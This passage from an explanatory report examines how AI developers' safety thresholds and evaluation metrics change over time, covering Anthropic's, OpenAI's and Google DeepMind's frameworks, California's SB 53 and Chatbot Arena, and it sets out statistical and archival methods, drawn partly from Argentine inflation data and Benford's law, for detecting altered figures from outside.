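At the start of November 2026, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

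The wording allows this, since either observed or expected progress is enough to meet the threshold. There is a good case for including expected progress, because an early warning that waits for full proof comes too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast made inside a company, as they can check an observation against data. A developer can also choose when to start expecting something. The November statement doesn't answer METR's question about July, because a company can meet the threshold based on expected progress without conceding that it had misjudged its earlier models.

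It is also unclear which requirements the statement triggers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the threshold counts as crossed because of future models, the policy leaves unclear whether any existing model qualifies.

Anthropic declared that it had crossed a threshold less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause. That fits Williams and Freund's argument that companies will report a crossing more readily when the consequences for them are milder. One case can't prove this, particularly since Anthropic may have had another reason to report the crossing. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors could sue over a misleading filing.

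### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it cut the risk levels in each category from four (low, medium, high and critical) to two (High and Critical). Earlier models, including o1-preview, had been rated medium for biological risk. o1-preview could help experts plan known threats, but a later model with the same ability would only be classed as below High. The ratings from before and after April 2025 therefore don't form a continuous series.

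The same rewrite removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk that the company tracked and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The two companies were looking at much the same technology, but a model that was very good at changing people's minds could cross a threshold for that ability only at Google DeepMind. A table comparing how many thresholds each company's models had crossed would therefore mislead.

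OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to match competitors' weaker safeguards, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. Readers need the public acknowledgement to know that the requirements have changed.

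Such a clause lets the required safeguards change even when OpenAI's model, test and threshold stay the same. OpenAI starts from strong requirements and may relax them if other companies are careless. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy starts from weaker requirements, which Anthropic promises to strengthen if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Under either policy, readers have to follow several companies to know what one of them currently requires of itself.

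### A procedure for changing a threshold

Developers will keep rewriting thresholds, often for good reasons, and a procedure can make the rewriting easier to trust.

1. The developer publishes a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. For a complete rewrite, it adds a table that lists every old commitment and says whether the company kept, changed or dropped it.
2. It gives a reason for each change that affects a line, a test or a safeguard, and states whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser.
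3. It publishes the new text a month before it takes effect. A stricter rule can take effect at once.
4. It does not loosen a line or its safeguards for a model whose assessment has begun.
5. It judges its latest model under both texts and publishes both verdicts.

A literal ban on policy changes during an assessment would be permanent at a company that is always testing something. The company can avoid this by fixing the policy text for each model on the day its testing starts, so that a looser version applies only to the next model. In May 2025, this rule would have kept Claude Opus 4 under the old security standard, and Anthropic would have had to disclose whether it met that standard.

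The double verdict matters most when the words are vague, because it forces the company to commit itself to a reading. Applied to what was public about Anthropic in November 2026, it would look roughly like this:

| Wording | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2025: automates an entry-level researcher | Unknown; Anthropic ruled it out for Opus 4.6 in February, with difficulty |
| February 2026, read as doubled productivity | Crossed by a wide margin if staff are even roughly right that AI speeds them up about 12-fold |
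| February 2026, read as doubled progress | Depends on the average pace of 2018–2024, which Anthropic once put at about 35-fold a year |
| July 2026, observed progress | Too close to call |
| July 2026, expected progress | Crossed, according to Anthropic |

California's SB 53 requires part of this procedure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

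| Step | Anthropic's own rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of texts | Differences recorded in a changelog | New text only |
| Reasons | Usually given, not required | Required for material changes |
| Timing | On or before the day the change takes effect | Up to 30 days after the change |
| Loosening during an assessment | Allowed | Allowed |
| Verdict under both texts | Not required | Not required |
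| Approval | Board, after consulting the trust | Left to the developer |

The law's main advantage is that the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Its timing requirement is weaker than the one in Anthropic's voluntary rule, since a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change four weeks later. People can also disagree about which changes are "material". Anthropic called the 2025 insider change a minor revision, while critics thought it might remove a large share of the technical staff from the security standard's scope.

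Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations and reserves its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy for the measures it considers most central. California may treat only the compliance framework as the legal document, in which case Anthropic could change the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to justify the change to the state. Readers tracking Anthropic's thresholds therefore need dated copies of both documents.

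## Checking from outside whether a metric has changed

Anyone can compare dated copies of a safety policy if the company publishes them. Journalists, auditors and regulators often have less information, sometimes only the latest number and a reason to doubt it. They can still compare archived copies, measure the same thing independently, look at related series, run statistical tests on the digits, or run an unchanged AI model on both versions of a test. Each check can detect only some kinds of change.

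### Comparing old copies

The easiest check is to compare an old copy of the text with the new one, including footnotes, grading instructions and any public code, because producers often put the working definition there. A Fortune journalist found five altered figures in OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra this way. Outsiders should save their own copies on the day of publication, since public web archives save pages irregularly. If an archive has copies only from 3 March and 20 June, readers can't tell from these copies alone whether a change came before or after a product launch in May.

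Old data can reveal changes that no text mentions. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers, and a public repository keeps earlier versions of its rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used that history from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes without notice, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. Changes to the site have since become easier to follow. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the company has logged all changes to its ranking method since July 2025.

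Comparing copies of a metric's definition can't reveal a change that nobody wrote down, such as graders becoming stricter. It also doesn't show how much a change affected the metric's value.

### Measuring Argentina's prices again

A number can be wrong even if its definition hasn't changed. To find out, someone has to measure the same thing separately, as the economist Alberto Cavallo did for Argentine inflation while the government controlled the official index. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he used software to record the price of every product on supermarket websites in five countries, about 20,000 per retailer, every day from October 2007 to March 2011.

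For each category of goods, Cavallo averaged the daily price changes of the $n$ products in it:

$$R_t = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,t-1}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the price of product $i$ on day $t$. Multiplying the daily changes together gives an index for the category. Cavallo combined the category indexes using the official weights and compared the result with the official figures for food, drinks and household products. In Argentina, online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, against 8.38% in the official data.

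Results from the other four countries made innocent explanations for that gap unlikely, such as online prices rising faster than shop prices or the method exaggerating inflation. Online inflation averaged 3.00% in Chile, where the official figure was 3.19%, and 27.43% in Venezuela, where it was 29.38%. The averages were also close in Brazil and Colombia, so a flaw in the method would have had to affect Argentina alone.

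Cavallo then checked whether something peculiar to Argentina could explain the gap. Inflation was also much higher than the official index at a second, online-only supermarket with richer customers, and among the 597 products that had been under government price controls at some point. For the most useful test, Cavallo copied the official basket of basic foods, whose contents and weights INDEC had documented. The basket's price rose by 91% using online prices and by 31% in the official figures. Because both baskets followed the same definition, a redefinition could not explain the difference.

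The study is much weaker evidence of how officials produced the false figures. An index that rose at a third of the online rate followed the official one closely, so Cavallo suspected that someone had altered the totals rather than thousands of separate prices. But the beef and bread prices that INDEC's union released in 2012 were also far too low, so officials may have altered both.

An outside evaluator can copy this design for AI by writing new prompts from a developer's published definition and running them on several companies' models. If the results match the published figures for four companies but not for the fifth, the prompts are probably sound and the fifth company should explain the difference.

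### Series that should move together

It is often easier to use figures that already exist. Argentina's government published a GDP deflator, a broad price index used to remove inflation from economic growth. The deflator moved closely with the official consumer price index from 1994 to 2006, then rose much faster than it from 2007. Cavallo's explanation for the gap is that a deflator as low as the consumer index would have implied growth of over 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed, and that few people outside economics watch the deflator. The government also raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which makes little sense if prices were rising by less than 10%.

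Surveys of people's impressions can also serve as a related series. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) plots Argentina's official index against a Di Tella University survey of perceived inflation, and the two diverge after the government took over INDEC, the national statistics agency.

The best series to check a metric against is one that the metric's producer doesn't control or would lose too much by falsifying. Two series can still diverge when neither has been falsified. The GDP deflator includes exports and goods that companies buy, so a jump in export prices would raise it without changing what shoppers pay. In Argentina, the deflator and the consumer price index had agreed closely for twelve years, so a sudden gap was hard to dismiss, but few AI metrics have a history that long.

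Comparing a developer's figures with outside evidence can reveal redefinitions as well as false figures. Suppose a developer reports half as many harmful answers as last year, but outside testers break its safeguards as often as before and users complain as much. The developer may have changed its test, or its new safeguards may work only on the kind of request in that test. The mismatch is a reason to investigate the figure, but doesn't establish which explanation is right.

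### Testing the digits

In many large collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share that begin with the digit $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Benford's law predicts that the first digit will be 1 in 30.1% of cases and 9 in 4.6%. Steady growth produces this pattern because a budget of €1 million has to double before its first digit becomes 2, while one of €9 million needs to grow by only 11% to reach €10 million. A steadily growing quantity therefore spends more time with low first digits. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly, or to favour figures just below a limit.

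Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, used Benford's law to test the figures that EU governments had sent to Eurostat for checks on their deficits. Greece's data deviated most from the law among the euro countries. Muller (2011), in *Statistics could have detected manipulated Greek finances*, called such results circumstantial evidence and argued that an early warning system based on them would be easy to set up.

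The early warning would have been less clear at the time than it looked afterwards. The study appeared when everyone already knew about Greece, and some country always comes first in a ranking. If 27 honest countries each had a 5% chance of failing the test, the chance that at least one would fail is

$$1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 75\%$$

Romania, Latvia and Belgium ranked just behind Greece on the Benford's law test, according to an article by the economist Tim Harford quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Benford’s Law and Greece*. An investigator who treated a high ranking as proof of fraud would have had to accuse them too. The test can also miss real fraud. Harford notes that Bernard Madoff's invented monthly returns conformed to Benford's law.

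Tests based on Benford's law usually miss redefinitions. Nye and Moul (2007), in *The Political Economy of Numbers*, point out that neutral transformations should preserve conformity with the law. For example, dividing every figure by three leaves the expected shares of first digits the same. A government that leaves hospital bills out of its deficit can still report genuine sums for everything else. Much of the Greek misreporting was of this kind, so the test may have flagged Greece because other figures in its accounts were invented, or by chance.

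Benford's law is even less useful for AI scores. When most models score between 80% and 99%, nearly every score begins with 8 or 9. It works better to check whether a score is arithmetically possible for the stated number of prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts, each asked once, can only give rates in steps of 0.1 percentage points. In the worked example at the start, the failure rate was 4.44% after the developer removed 100 prompts. A reader who saw both decimal places would know that the developer had changed the number of prompts or asked some of them more than once.

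### Running an unchanged model on both versions

Outsiders who can get both versions of an AI test can measure the effect of the change directly. Suppose a company keeps the same 500 prompts but rewrites the grading instructions. Its old model answered 88% of the prompts safely under version 1, and its new model answered 94% safely under version 2. A journalist downloads an open-weight model, whose files are public, and runs it on both versions. Because the files stay the same, the model can serve as a reference.

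| Reference model | Safe under version 2 | Unsafe under version 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under version 1 | 420 | 10 | 430 |
| Unsafe under version 1 | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The reference model's score rises from 86% to 91%. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this, using only the 45 prompts with different results. If both versions were equally strict, random variation would tip about as many prompts one way as the other. Here 35 became safe and 10 became unsafe:

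$$\chi^2 = \frac{(35-10)^2}{35+10} \approx 13.9$$

The probability of a split at least this uneven is about 1 in 4,000 by an exact calculation. Comparing only the totals, as if they came from two unrelated sets of prompts, would give about 1 in 80. Pairing makes the evidence stronger because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts.

The new instructions therefore added about five points to the reference model's score, with a 95% range of 2.4 to 7.6. The company reported a gain of six points. If the instructions helped its models by the same amount, only about one point came from the new model, and the true change could be between a 1.6-point decline and a 3.6-point gain. That range doesn't include the chance variation in the company's own scores. The effect may also differ between models, so the journalist should repeat the test with a stronger and a weaker reference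 model. If the company had replaced some of the prompts, McNemar's test would work only for the prompts that both versions share.

If the grader is an AI model, its supplier may update it without changing its name. The journalist can check for this by saving the reference model's answers and having the current grader mark last year's answers again. If the marks change, the grader has changed. Having it also mark 100 answers that people have already labelled would show whether it has become more accurate or only more lenient.

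A reference model that runs on its developer's servers can be updated without notice too. Running both versions of the test on the same day, with their prompts mixed together, keeps an update from affecting one version more than the other. Rerunning the old version of the test and comparing the result with last year's can show whether the model or the grader has drifted.

The same model name can also refer to different versions. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on Arena's leaderboard had been customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version. Until then, anyone using the leaderboard score as a baseline for the public version was using the score of a different model.

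Outsiders can't do any of these checks on a private test. They can only ask the company, or an evaluator with access, to run an old model on both versions of the test.

### Results that nobody publishes

A company can also keep the test the same, try many models on it and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let companies do this. They collected about 5,800 votes between January and March 2025 and identified the makers of the site's unnamed models, partly from the models' answers about their identity. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the three months. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

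Choosing the best score inflates it because each score includes some luck. If $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$ are the estimated scores of $N$ equally good variants,

$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_1] \quad \text{for } N \ge 2$$

To test this, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a company that keeps the higher score and drops the lower one benefits from that noise. The margins were about ±21 points, wide enough that the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

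The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in one place that ten variants gained about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that 20 gained about 50. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. But *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, shows that this estimate came from identical submissions, whereas real variants differ. For example, two versions of a larger model that the researchers submitted scored 1097 and 1059.

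Arena argues that part of such a gain is real, because private testing helps companies find their best model. That is fair, though the best model for Arena's voters may not be best for other purposes. Neither Arena nor the researchers are neutral. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this in the paper.

Arena now labels the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. This should remove most of the gain from luck. But companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately, so readers don't learn how many they tried. Willison criticised Arena's first response for skipping this point. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each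 company to, say, three private variants at a time.

Published figures alone rarely reveal this kind of selection. A journalist should ask how many models or runs the company tested before the one it reported, and what happened to the rest. These questions are just as useful for a safety test in a system card.

### Comparing editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. Expert reviewers read a file of evidence and give each company a letter grade in six domains. The institute then converts the grades to numbers and averages them. News reports compare each edition with the last.

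| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) list all their indicators, so readers can see what changed between the first two columns. The winter edition, which used evidence up to November, dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks. It added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety and three indicators of whether companies had signed or endorsed particular commitments. It also moved the indicator on lobbying from governance to information sharing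 and renamed it "policy engagement". If reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally, that move would reduce lobbying's weight in the overall score from 3.3% to 1.7%.

Two domains changed substantially. The current harms domain lost the two attack tests, and OpenAI's grade there fell from B to C−. The information sharing domain grew from six indicators to ten, and DeepSeek's grade there rose from F to C−. The indicator lists for safety frameworks and existential safety stayed the same, so grades in those domains are easier to compare.

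An indicator can keep its name while the evidence behind it changes. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a sheet on tests for dangerous capabilities. The sheet rated how much detail companies had disclosed as high, moderate or minimal, and gave page counts of 122 for Anthropic's system card and 17 for Google's. The November sheet has neither and instead describes each test's scope and methods, so reviewers may well have judged the same disclosure differently.

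DeepSeek's scores seem to have changed for reasons besides the company's behaviour. DeepSeek and Z.ai, the two Chinese companies in both 2025 editions, gained 0.65 and 0.50 points in less than five months, while no Western company gained more than 0.32. Both may have improved, but the new indicators or the two new reviewers could also have raised their scores. The next edition kept all 35 indicators and added two on safety incidents and military use, yet DeepSeek lost most of its gain. Its grade for information sharing fell to D−, although the ten indicators in that domain were the same.

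The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that keeping its indicators "largely stable" makes progress visible over time. "Largely stable" describes the latest change to the indicators better than the one before it. The top three companies have kept the same order in all three editions. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little, but xAI's fall of 0.52 points is large enough to deserve attention, although xAI also didn't return the latest survey.

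Outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only the indicators that all editions share, because reviewers grade whole domains and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute could solve this with little extra work by asking each new panel to also grade two companies' files from the previous edition, which would serve the same purpose as a reference model. It could also open each edition with a list of changes, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) did when it changed its indicators for the first time.

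### Judging intent

Once evidence shows that a metric changed, people will ask whether the producer meant to mislead them. Outsiders can look for signs of such intent.

| | More suspicious | Less suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Just before a bad figure was due | On a date set long before |
| Direction | Flatters the producer, as earlier changes did | Makes the producer look worse |
| Notice | None until someone asked | Given before anyone knew the effect |
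| Who gained | The people who approved the change | People with no say in it |
| Data for a recalculation | Withheld or deleted | Old and new results published together |

The most telling sign is usually whether the producer releases enough data for others to work out the effect of the change. A producer can't always choose when a fault is discovered or which way the correction goes, but it can nearly always release that data. Privacy, security or cost may prevent it from publishing everything, but they seldom prevent it from publishing one old result under both definitions.

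It is easy to read too much into a metric change that comes shortly before a model launch. If a company launches a model every six weeks, about a third of its changes would fall within the two weeks before a launch even if it picked the dates at random. A pattern of changes that favor the company can also mislead, because people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the result. Honest staff who check only the disappointing scores will mostly find errors whose correction helps their employer.

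The British crime-counting rules of 1998 easily pass the tests of notice, direction and data. Argentina's decision in 2026 to postpone its new price index does badly on timing, direction and who gained, and announcing it openly did not improve the reason for it. The changes to the AI Safety Index made its editions harder to compare, but they give little reason for suspicion, since they moved grades in both directions and the institute had no obvious stake in DeepSeek's score.

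Proving intent normally requires internal documents or witnesses. Investigators could describe what World Bank managers had done to China's ranking because the Bank's board had hired them to find out. A journalist with only the published rankings could have shown at most that the figures looked odd.

### Publishing a change without a motive

A change is worth reporting even if nobody can establish why it happened. Before reporting it, the journalist should send the producer the calculation and ask what the last published figure would have been under the new definition. A specific question is harder to evade than a general request for comment, and the answer may settle the matter.

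The report should then give both definitions, the earliest and latest possible dates of the change, its measured effect, and the places where the journalist looked for an announcement. Words such as "manipulated" and "rigged" claim a motive, and "quietly" hints at one. For the invented company above, a fair report might read:

> The company rewrote its grading instructions between versions 1 and 2 of its safety test. The same model scores 86% under the old instructions and 91% under the new ones. The company reported a six-point improvement without mentioning the new instructions in its report or its list of changes. The company says the old instructions counted some harmless answers as unsafe.

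An auditor would add that the two published scores are not comparable. A regulator with the power could demand the old model's results under both versions of the metric. If those results show that most of the improvement was real, the journalist should report that as prominently as the original finding.
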